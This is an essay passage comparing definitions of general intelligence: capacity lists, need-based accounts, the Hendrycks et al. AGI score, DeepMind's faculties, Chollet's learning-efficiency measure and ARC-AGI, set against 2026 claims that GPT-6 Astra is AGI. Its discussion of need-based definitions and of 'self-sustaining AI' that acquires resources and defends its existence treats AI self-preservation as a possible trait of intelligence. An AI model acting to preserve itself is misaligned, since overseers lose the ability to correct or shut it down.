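# Definitions of general intelligence: cognitive capacities or the satisfaction of needs

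## What a definition of general intelligence has to settle

General intelligence is intelligence that carries over from one field to another, rather than skill at a single task. Psychologists have been trying to define intelligence in people since at least 1905, and "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is the usual name for a machine whose intelligence is general. No definition is generally accepted. One person who calls an AI system generally intelligent may mean that it can reason, learn and remember across many fields, while another may mean that it can look after its own needs and attend to what matters to it. If a machine reasoned superbly but had no needs, these two people could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent.

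In September 2026 two of the most prominent people in the industry said that AGI had arrived. On the 3rd OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, on whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, "I think it might be about this model", and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes a stronger statement from him: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train the model, wrote on X: "AGI has arrived." The rest of his post, which Fox Business printed in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, is about speed and chips. He wrote that it took four years to get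 from ChatGPT to Astra, that more than 100,000 processors were behind the model, and that 400,000 more were on the way.

The AGI Society, a researchers' association with its own conference and journal, reviewed both statements a week after the launch and reported in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a specific definition, test or threshold of evidence. But according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Brockman was relying on an OpenAI definition of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. Fox Business gives a different OpenAI definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The same article reports that Huang and Nvidia had earlier defined AGI by top-tier scores on professional exams. According to TechSpot (2026), Huang had also declared AGI once before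 in 2026, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. These are different claims, since a system could get the top score on every bar exam and still be unable to run a law office for a week.

Brockman seems to be aware of this. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" in press remarks relayed in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that some model, perhaps the previous one, Astra or the next, would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He was predicting what people will be willing to call AGI, which is a separate question from whether any current system is AGI. Nobody can answer the second question until the term is defined.

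### Definition, test and theory

The definition of fever, for example, is a body temperature above the normal range. The test is a thermometer reading, and the theory is that during an infection the brain raises the temperature at which it holds the body. A broken thermometer does not change what fever is, and doctors recognised fever for centuries while holding the wrong theory of it.

People often use a test of intelligence in place of a definition, sometimes on purpose. The mathematician Alan Turing, writing in 1950, thought "intelligent" too ill-defined to argue about. As Brockman retells it in the Stratechery interview, Turing replaced the definition with a test: if a person cannot tell the machine's conversation from a human being's, call the machine intelligent. The psychologist E. G. Boring had done much the same for people in 1923, when he wrote that intelligence is what intelligence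 tests measure. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes his line. Defining intelligence by a test makes the term precise, but then nobody can call the test a bad one. If intelligence just means passing the test, a machine that passes by a trick is intelligent, and anyone who wants to object needs an idea of intelligence that does not come from the test.

A definition can also include a theory of how intelligence works. Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether AGI requires a model that learns continuously, or whether one that writes notes to itself will do. Brockman replied that the mechanism is a detail, and that he cares whether the system can learn and adapt to "what your needs are". He is right to keep the mechanism out of the definition, and I think most philosophers would agree.

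But the needs he mentions are the user's, and several definitions discussed later depend on whether a system has needs of its own.

The psychologist Hans Eysenck used letters to distinguish the levels. In Legg and Hutter's collection, his Intelligence A is the biology of the brain, B is what shows in real-life behaviour, and C is the score on a test. Most disputes about AGI concern Intelligence B, but the people in them mostly cite test scores.

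### Capacities, goals and needs

A *capacity* is something a system can do, such as reason, learn, remember or perceive, whether or not doing so is useful to the system. A man who learned long division at school still has the capacity to do it, even if he now always uses a calculator.

A *goal* is a result that an agent pursues, such as catching the 8.15 train. It may come from outside, for example if an employer wants the passenger in Leeds by ten, and it is complete once the passenger is on board. A *need* is a condition that must continue to hold for an agent to keep existing, functioning or doing well. Nobody assigns a person the need for food, and breakfast does not end it, because the person has to eat again by evening.

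*Motivation* is whatever moves an agent to act for a goal or a need, as thirst gets a sleeper out of bed for a glass of water. It can fail while the need remains: old people sometimes run short of water without feeling thirsty. *Attention* is the psychological ability to select what is relevant and shut out the rest. A parent who sleeps through the traffic and wakes at the baby's cough is showing it. (Engineers use the same word for a component of neural networks, which is a different thing.)

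The main dispute is between capacity-based and need-based definitions. On a capacity-based definition, a system is generally intelligent if it has enough cognitive capacities to a high enough degree. On a need-based definition, it is generally intelligent if it can satisfy many different needs of its own by its own abilities. The need-based definition excludes a houseplant, because its owner meets most of its needs, and a hospital's scheduling software, because the many needs it helps to meet are all other people's.

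A definition also has to distinguish "general" from "human-level". Generality is breadth, and how well a system performs is a second dimension, as Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. On his account, the first large language models were barely articulate yet general, though some of the researchers he interviewed deny that even today's models are general. The calculator is enough to show that breadth and level are different. People confuse them because humans are the only uncontested case of general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, calls the human level "an arbitrary point". OpenAI's definition combines breadth, level and autonomy by requiring an autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. An ordinary office clerk is surely generally intelligent but would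 fail this definition, because the clerk does not outperform humans at most work.

### The theorem prover and the crow

A hypothetical program takes minutes to prove any theorem that someone types into it. A blind search through all possible proofs could also prove any theorem that follows from a fixed set of axioms, if it had unlimited time. The program does nothing between requests. It does not explore related problems or try to stop anyone from unplugging it.

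An imaginary crow finds food in winter and summer, remembers where it hid some of it, watches for hawks, builds a nest and raises its chicks until they can fly, but it will never prove anything. Like the program, this crow is invented, and what real crows can do is a matter for evidence.

Each definition has to classify both the program and the crow, a deliberately difficult pair. The program surpasses every mathematician in a single field. The crow is nowhere near human level, but it copes with a wide range of its own problems.

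The descriptions leave open how the program and the crow acquired their abilities, which is decisive for some definitions. In *Types of intelligence*, a section of his online book, the computer scientist Pei Wang counts theorem proving among the abilities he would rather call skill or expertise. He reserves "intelligence" for a system's general ability to acquire skills. For animals, he follows the older distinction between instinct, which a species inherits, and intelligence, which an individual shows by learning from experience, however simple or complex the behaviour. A crow that hatched with all its abilities would rate poorly by that standard, as would a theorem prover that had never learned anything.

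### Seventy definitions

The dispute is much older than AI. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, collected about seventy definitions of intelligence: 18 from dictionaries and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from their own field.

Some of the psychologists defined intelligence by listing mental abilities. N. E. Haggerty's whole definition is "Sensation, perception, association, memory, imagination, discrimination, judgement and reasoning". F. N. Freeman's list includes quickness of response and span of attention. A statement signed by 52 experts describes intelligence as one very general capability, but also lists what it involves, including reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Cyril Burt explicitly excluded motivation, saying that anyone measuring a child's intelligence should try to rule out the effects of zeal, interest and industry.

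Others defined intelligence by its purpose. Alfred Binet, writing with Théodore Simon in 1905, put judgement at the centre of intelligence, described it as a faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances, and stressed its importance for practical life. S. S. Colvin called a person intelligent insofar as he has learned, or can learn, to adjust to his environment, and Rudolf Pintner spoke of adapting to relatively new situations in life. Robert Sternberg defines intelligence as skill in attaining whatever one wants from life within one's own society and culture. Kevin Warwick, whom the collection places among the AI researchers, defines it as "the mental ability to sustain successful life."

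Several definitions combine capacities and needs. Anne Anastasi defined intelligence as a combination of the abilities required for survival and advancement in a particular culture. D. K. Simonton named memory, retrieval and problem solving, and described them as capacities that let an individual adapt and thrive. If Simonton's definition listed only the capacities, the theorem prover would have at least one of them, and if it required only adapting and thriving, dandelions would qualify. Someone who defines intelligence by needs therefore has to explain why dandelions are not intelligent. Someone who defines it by capacities has to explain why memory and reasoning count but digestion does not, ideally without appealing to what memory and reasoning are useful for, since that would bring needs back into the definition.

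Legg and Hutter think that many of the definitions, suitably interpreted, are equivalent. They pick out the recurring features (an agent dealing with an environment, success at some goal, adaptation to different goals and surroundings) and combine them into a single definition about achieving goals in a wide range of environments. This replaces Anastasi's "survival" and Warwick's "successful life" with "goals". Someone else can give an agent a goal, and the agent can finish it within hours, whereas staying alive is an ongoing need of the agent's own. The combined definition leaves open whether this difference matters.

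### Four standards

Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively correct, though they hold that some are more concise, precise and general than others. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set standards for this kind of choice in 1950, when he wanted to replace the loose everyday concept of probability with an exact one. He required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) applies these four requirements to intelligence.

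He first distinguishes a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which proposes how to use it. A researcher may propose a use that departs from the usual one, so the common objection "but that isn't what people mean by intelligent" counts against a working definition but doesn't refute it.

A definition should still stay close to ordinary use. Carnap wanted the new concept to work in most cases where people had used the old one, though he allowed considerable differences. Wang argues that a definition of intelligence that does not fit a normal human being is about something else. He considers a definition too human-centred if it rules out the possibility of intelligent animals or aliens, and too loose if it counts a program for sorting lists as intelligent.

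Exactness means that the definition gives a rule for deciding whether a system is intelligent or, if intelligence comes in degrees, how intelligent it is. Wang therefore warns against defining it through "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" unless one has defined those first. Mathematical precision helps but isn't enough, since people still argue about how to apply the axioms of probability. In need-based definitions, "need" is hardly more exact than "intelligence" until someone specifies which needs count and how to tell that a system has them. Capacity-based definitions have the same problem until they specify what counts as "enough" or "high enough".

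Carnap asked for a concept to be only as simple as his other three requirements permit. Wang wants simplicity because a simpler concept is easier to use. Boring's definition of intelligence by tests is about as simple as a definition can be, but it cannot be used to judge whether a crow is intelligent.

Carnap and Wang mean slightly different things by fruitfulness. For Carnap, a fruitful concept helps scientists formulate general laws. Wang wants a definition that guides people building intelligent machines, mainly by separating the features of human intelligence that a machine must reproduce from those it can do without. Suppose that intelligence in crows, octopuses and people follows common laws that biologists can state only in terms of needs. A need-based definition would then be fruitful in Carnap's sense, but it wouldn't help an engineer building a machine to prove theorems.

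The standards also conflict with one another. In *Working Definition*, a companion page to his online book, Wang notes that a more exact and simple definition is often further from the word's original meaning, while keeping everyday usage unchanged would leave a theory too vague to be fruitful. He expects researchers to agree on the four standards but weight them differently, and he regards the weights as subjective. Chen (2026) uses the same four to compare six definitions, including IQ testing, complex problem solving and adaptation to an environment. He complains that existing definitions are too human-centred to compare people and machines fairly. In doing so, he gives heavy weight to whether a definition applies beyond humans. Someone who mainly wants to know whether a machine can take over an accountant's job has little reason to weight this the same way.

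## Definitions that score a list of cognitive capacities

A definition of general intelligence based on capacities has to specify which capacities count. Psychologists have spent more than a century drawing up a list by applying factor analysis to test results. The most detailed capacity-based definition of AGI takes its list from them.

### From test scores to factors

Suppose a thousand people take ten tests, including vocabulary, mental arithmetic, jigsaw-like puzzles and repeating digits backwards. The correlation between two tests is close to 1 if the people who do well on one also do well on the other, close to 0 if the scores are unrelated, and negative if the people who do well on one do badly on the other. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that mental tests almost always correlate positively, though people who read all day might instead have been worse at puzzles.

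Spearman explained the pattern with a single hidden variable he called g, for general intelligence. In his model, a person's score on a test is that person's g multiplied by a number belonging to the test (its loading), plus a remainder unrelated to the other tests. The correlation between two tests then equals the product of their loadings. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 and arithmetic 0.7, the two should correlate at 0.56. Factor analysis finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations.

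A related calculation, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people. If all ten tests correlate with one another at 0.5, this sum captures (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 55%, of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives the usual share for human test batteries as 40 to 60%.

One hidden variable rarely reproduces all the correlations. If vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.75 but their loadings on g predict only 0.56, the analyst adds a narrower factor for whatever else the two tests share. John Carroll surveyed decades of such analyses and in 1993 arranged the results in three layers, with g at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow ones at the bottom. Combined with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, this became the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC. One version, described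 in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), has 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory, processing speed, smell and touch.

Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that each test might draw on many small abilities, and that any two tests would correlate simply because they share some of them. In that case g would resemble a price index, which summarises price changes without causing them. Krakauer reports that independently built test batteries give values of g that correlate above 0.95. That is good evidence that the summary is stable, but it is also consistent with Thomson's account.

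Factors also describe differences between people. If everybody could remember exactly seven digits, memory for digits would correlate with nothing and drop out of the analysis, though everybody would still have it. Factor analysis can only find structure among the tests that researchers chose to give. Because they gave no test of digestion, the analysis cannot explain why memory counts as intelligence and digestion does not.

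In psychology, as Krakauer points out, "general intelligence" refers to the correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. Definitions of AGI mostly count abilities, using psychology's list but omitting g, the general factor inferred from those correlations.

### A score out of a hundred

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. The 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, who helped to build CHC. They drop CHC's broad abilities that are physical or depend on senses such as touch, because they want to measure an AI's mind rather than its sensors and limbs. The remaining abilities become ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system with all 100 points is an AGI.

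| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
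| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The points come from tests, many of them written for people. For the 2 science points, a system needs the top mark in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) on the American exams that let school pupils earn university credit. The 3 writing points require at least 4 out of 6 on the essays of a graduate admissions test. Arithmetic requires more than 95% on a set of primary-school word problems, without a calculator. For a point in adaptation, the system has to sort cards by an unstated rule, learning only whether each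 choice was right, and GPT-5 failed this test.

Other tasks come with examples but no pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade these tasks themselves and accept that different graders may give different scores. This is a weakness by Carnap's standard of exactness, though a small one compared with having no test at all.

Long-term memory storage was the largest gap. The tests of this capacity include recalling yesterday's conversation, repeating a grocery list and laying out a balance sheet in the format agreed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a system without it to a person with amnesia. Developers compensate by giving the model a very long text to work from, or a way to look things up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they are expensive and fail when a task takes days or weeks.

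A longer test could settle that argument, because it is about performance. But suppose a system writes the grocery list in a file, reads the file the next morning and gets every item right. It has done what the test requires, so an examiner who still gives it 0 must have a theory of how memory ought to work, and the definition would then depend on that theory. Hendrycks and colleagues turn off outside tools for some tests and allow web search for questions about current affairs, so the score may depend on whether the file counts as part of the system.

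A well-educated adult would probably not score 100 either. By the paper's own account, 100 stands for somebody who has mastered all the tested areas, rather than somebody with a degree. A deaf historian would lose most of the 10 points for hearing and another 2 for auditory working memory. She is clearly generally intelligent, so either the pass mark should be below 100 or the definition excludes some of the people it uses as its standard.

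Nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model, so there is none for GPT-6 Astra to compare with Brockman's announcement. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, uses the 2025 figures. Because the table describes older systems, some of its zeros may well be out of date. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so later models cannot score higher there even if they are better at it.

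### What averaging hides

A system that scores 60% in all ten domains has the same arithmetic mean as one that scores 100% in six and 0% in four. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 60% for the first system and 0% for the second, because a single zero makes the product zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could reach a total of 90 points with no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

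Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strength in one domain should not make up for failure in another. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p: raise each score to the power p, average the results and take the p-th root. When p is 1 this gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. Fourati calculates the average for every p from −1 to 1 and then takes the mean of those averages. GPT-5 comes out at 24% and GPT-4 at 7%. (He worked from an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5 had 58 points instead of 57.)

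The 24% depends heavily on how Fourati handles scores of zero. Zeros would break the formula, so Fourati replaces them with one in a million. With a floor of 1% instead, the same formula gives GPT-5 about 36%. No practical memory test could distinguish a score of one in a million from a score of 1%, so evidence can't settle the choice of floor, which accounts for about a third of the higher figure.

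How one divides up the list matters even more. The 16-ability version of CHC treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but newer versions separate them, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Merging them would give GPT-5 a single score of 20% for long-term memory instead of 0% for storage and 40% for retrieval. Without any change in what GPT-5 can do, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 61% and its geometric mean from 0% to 54%.

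A geometric mean also probably gives too much weight to a single zero. After brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events and needed care for the rest of his life, but his IQ stayed above average. Few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence, yet a geometric mean would give him a score close to 0. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) sets a similarly strict standard for what he calls human-capable AGI, which has to be at least as good as people in every major aspect of intelligence. He doesn't require this of general intelligence as such, and Molaison's case suggests that he is right not to.

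### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoid the problem of averaging by giving no total. The paper comes from Google DeepMind, and Shane Legg is among its authors. It lists ten "faculties". Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
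- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back a habitual response

Problem solving and social cognition complete the list, and each combines several of the basic faculties.

DeepMind's list overlaps heavily with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but the DeepMind researchers drew on psychology and neuroscience generally rather than on factor analysis alone, so their list has separate entries for attention and metacognition. Hendrycks and colleagues put the control of attention under on-the-spot reasoning and spread social skills over several domains. They give 30 of their 100 points to general knowledge, literacy and mathematics, which in DeepMind's scheme fall mostly under memory, perception, generation and reasoning. DeepMind includes control of a body or robot. It leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware,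 but recommends measuring it anyway.

Burnell and colleagues would test a system on unpublished tasks for each of ten faculties. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile shows what percentage of the sample the system beats in each faculty. They describe a system above the human median in all ten as matching at least half of the sample. This understates the achievement, because if scores follow a bell curve and any two faculties correlate at 0.5, only about one person in eleven is above the median in all ten. Burnell and colleagues also hold that a system which lags behind humans in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If "behind" means below the median, most people don't meet this standard either.

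They judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how, and count built-in tools as part of the system, so it would get credit for the file with the grocery list. They admit that this has awkward results, such as a history test that measures how well a system searches the web rather than what it remembers.

The framework has no results so far. The paper profiles three hypothetical systems and reports large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build such tests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions.

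### Whether machines have the same factors

CHC came from studying how people differ, and language models may differ from one another in other ways. A short test can stand for a capacity only if scores on it predict performance on other tasks that use the capacity. A child who can repeat eight digits backwards will probably also be good at mental multiplication, so psychologists can use digit repetition to test working memory. Researchers have to check whether the same is true of language models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites studies in which models' scores shifted considerably when only the names in an arithmetic problem were changed, which would make no difference to a child who can add.

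Several researchers have looked for factors by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, or standard set of questions, as a test. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor in the public results on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. These factors all look stronger than g in people.

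But if children aged four to sixteen all took the same tests, their scores would correlate strongly too, because older children are better at nearly everything. Similarly, newer models tend to score higher across benchmarks, which makes their scores correlate. Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only how far each model fell above or below the line. The general factor still explained 77% of the variation, so progress over time doesn't fully explain the correlation. However, 19 models is a small sample, and the correction doesn't account for size, which can differ enormously between two models released in the same month.

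Kearns fitted the kind of factor model that psychologists use for people to public results for open models on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The dominant factor seemed to be little more than a stand-in for a model's size, meaning its number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network). He then built a second statistical model in which size influences several capacities and the capacities influence the scores, with some measurement error. This model fitted the data better, and the dominant factor disappeared.

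The general factor would still be real if it mainly tracked model size, just as g in people would still exist if it depended entirely on brain size. But it would then show that larger models do better at most things, which gives no reason to think that "working memory" or "fluid reasoning" refers to anything inside them.

Shared training data is harder to rule out, and none of these studies does so. Most models learn from much the same internet text, and developers tune them for well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, and whose answers no model saw in training, then checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw, so they can't tell what would be unusual. Krakauer also discusses a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, who found a general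 factor across 591 models but preferred to call it achievement, because they thought the benchmarks mostly showed what models had learned and gave little evidence of fluid reasoning.

A list of ten domains depends less on g than on the broad abilities, and the evidence for those is thinner. When Krakauer removed the general factor, competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science questions, while primary-school arithmetic grouped with programming. Hendrycks and colleagues put both kinds of mathematics in one domain. If Krakauer's result holds up, their list divides machine abilities in the wrong places. But the arithmetic and programming tests were among the easier ones, so the groups may reflect difficulty rather than two kinds of ability.

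Krakauer also found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and took this as a sign of specialisation that the general factor had masked. But most of this negative correlation follows from how the general factor is calculated. It weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores add up to roughly zero, which alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25. He also reports that the general factor's share of the variation has fallen from 92% to 64% since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, but the later figure comes from only four models.

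Hendrycks and colleagues could defend their list without appealing to factor analysis. A driving examiner tests parking, mirrors and emergency stops because drivers need all of them, whether or not they are separate mental faculties. The ten domains could likewise be a checklist of things that educated adults can do. This defence is reasonable, but if they rely on it, a century of factor analysis no longer justifies the boundaries between the domains.

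### Motivation, the theorem prover and the crow

Neither list includes motivation, which Cyril Burt also excluded from intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues test planning, but the examiner supplies the goal, such as an itinerary for a trip to three cities. Their closest test to one of initiative is a memory test in which the system has to keep applying a user's preferences without a reminder. Burnell and colleagues include setting and maintaining goals under executive functions, and define selective attention by what is relevant to current goals. A system could meet both requirements while working entirely on somebody else's task. Burnell and colleagues treat what a system tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks, as a separate subject.

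Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately leave out needs. They define "self-sustaining AI" as an AI that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and they list it separately from AGI, as something that could arrive earlier or later. Goertzel, by contrast, includes self-preservation among the traits that people typically associate with general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues leaves open whether a system may wait for a prompt before doing anything. The definition presumably allows this, since nearly all of its tests begin with an instruction from the examiner.

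The theorem prover could get at most about 13 of the 100 points: 10 for mathematics, 2 for deduction and 1 for fast arithmetic. It would probably get fewer, because some of the mathematics questions are word problems and the prover accepts only theorems.

The crow would score close to 0 because the tests are in English. If an examiner redesigned them for birds, the crow would earn points for recognising hawks and for remembering where it hid its food, a kind of memory on which GPT-5 scored 0. The crow would still score 0 for reading and writing.

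Which of the two ranks higher depends on the weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also bases a measure of generality on CHC, but half of the score is for sensorimotor ability, meaning perception and movement. The other half is the average of quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. On this measure, a theorem prover with full marks for only quantitative reasoning would score 12.5%, and a crow with full marks for only sensorimotor ability would score 50%.

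Neither comes near the standard of an educated adult on any of these measures, so neither is generally intelligent. The crow's needs don't affect this result. It would get the same marks in an aviary where a keeper fed it and kept the hawks away.

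## Definitions that measure how efficiently a system learns

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) bases its definition of intelligence on how efficiently a system learns. If two children get full marks on a spelling test, but one read the list once and the other practised it every evening for a month, a list of capacities gives them the same score, even though the first child seems to learn faster.

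François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues that skill is weak evidence of intelligence in a machine because its developers can program in what they know about the task or supply unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that would also work on other tasks, but a chess program may owe all its skill to its programmers' intelligence. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He offers this as a useful definition for researchers and accepts that other definitions may also be valid.

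### How the formula works

The definition applies to a *scope*, which is a set of tasks. The evaluator assigns each task a value, which Chollet calls subjective. Someone interested in human-like intelligence would assign high values to tasks that matter to people and no value to tasks that play no part in human life.

The other terms measure information by the length of computer programs. A million zeros contain little information because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses contains far more, because almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can print it. For example, a task's shortest adequate solution might be a program of 1,000 bits.

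*Prior knowledge* is the share of the solution that the system contains before training. If the untrained system supplies 200 of the 1,000 bits, its prior knowledge is 0.2. *Experience* is the relevant information in the training examples that the system does not yet have, also as a share of the 1,000 bits. Information the system fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears. The *difficulty of generalising* is the share of the solution still missing given both the untrained system and the shortest program that gets every training example right. It is zero if that program also works on new cases.

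For each task, Chollet combines the terms like this:

value × skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

He then averages over the tasks in the scope. A system that learns a task only under some courses of training gets credit in proportion to how probable those courses are.

Suppose two systems become equally good at telling diseased leaves from healthy ones, a quick learner after 10 examples and a slow learner after 10 million. Both start with prior knowledge of 0.2, the difficulty of generalising is 0.4, and each example contains 80 bits of relevant information. The quick learner absorbs all 80 bits, so its experience is 10 × 80 / 1,000 = 0.8 and its ratio is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4. The slow learner absorbs so little from each example that nearly all 80 bits are still new to it the next time, so its experience is about 800,000 and its ratio about 0.0000005. The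 true gap would probably be wider, because the simplest rule that fits 10 million examples is likely to be close to the full solution, which makes generalising less difficult for the slow learner.

The number of examples matters only to the extent that they give the system new information. If the 10 million examples were the same ten repeated, and a system mastered the task on the first pass, the repeats would give it no new information and it would score the same as the quick learner.

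A developer could also build in 900 of the 1,000 bits. This system would need hardly any examples, but it would lack at most 100 bits of its solution, so its difficulty of generalising would be at most 0.1. With prior knowledge of 0.9 and experience of 0.1, it would score at most 0.1. A system that starts with the whole solution would score zero.

Nobody can calculate these scores for real systems, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does something. A program's length also depends on the programming language. Chollet notes that changing the language alters any length by at most a fixed amount, but for a short solution that amount could be larger than the solution. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, considers the measure highly subjective because it scores the software, while success also depends on the machine that runs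 it and on the surroundings, including the person who judges the result.

A language model that learns a new card game from ten examples was already trained on much of the internet. Chollet's formula counts whatever part of that training is relevant to the game as prior knowledge, just as it counts what a person inherits from evolution. Measuring either amount is impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge.

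*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. For example, an elderly judge may take months to learn the court's new software and still have better judgement than any of her colleagues.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet built a puzzle test, ARC-AGI-1, to approximate what he could not calculate. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The test-taker must infer the rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern, and draw the "after" for a new grid. The puzzles require only what Chollet thinks people are born with, such as a grasp of objects, small numbers and basic geometry. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The winning program in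 a 2020 contest scored about 20% using brute-force search. A second version in 2025 had rules with more steps, and people take about five minutes to solve its puzzles instead of thirty seconds.

Both versions are now close to solved. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table from the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 98.5% on the original puzzles and 95.8% on the second version. But the foundation suspects that some of this progress comes from training on similar puzzles. A model can generate millions of them, solve them, check the answers and train on the results. As evidence, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 was given only grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC, but used the correct ARC colour for each number in its reasoning.

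The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and a pointer. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The screen changes only after a move, so quick reflexes don't help.

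The foundation scores a system on each level by dividing a typical successful human's number of moves by the system's and squaring the result. A system that takes 20 moves where the human took 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more. The foundation stops a system once it has used five times as many moves as the human.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not describe the average person. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

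### GPT-6 Astra and its scaffolding

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Brockman's announcement, scored 62.7% on private games with one set-up and 99.9% with another.

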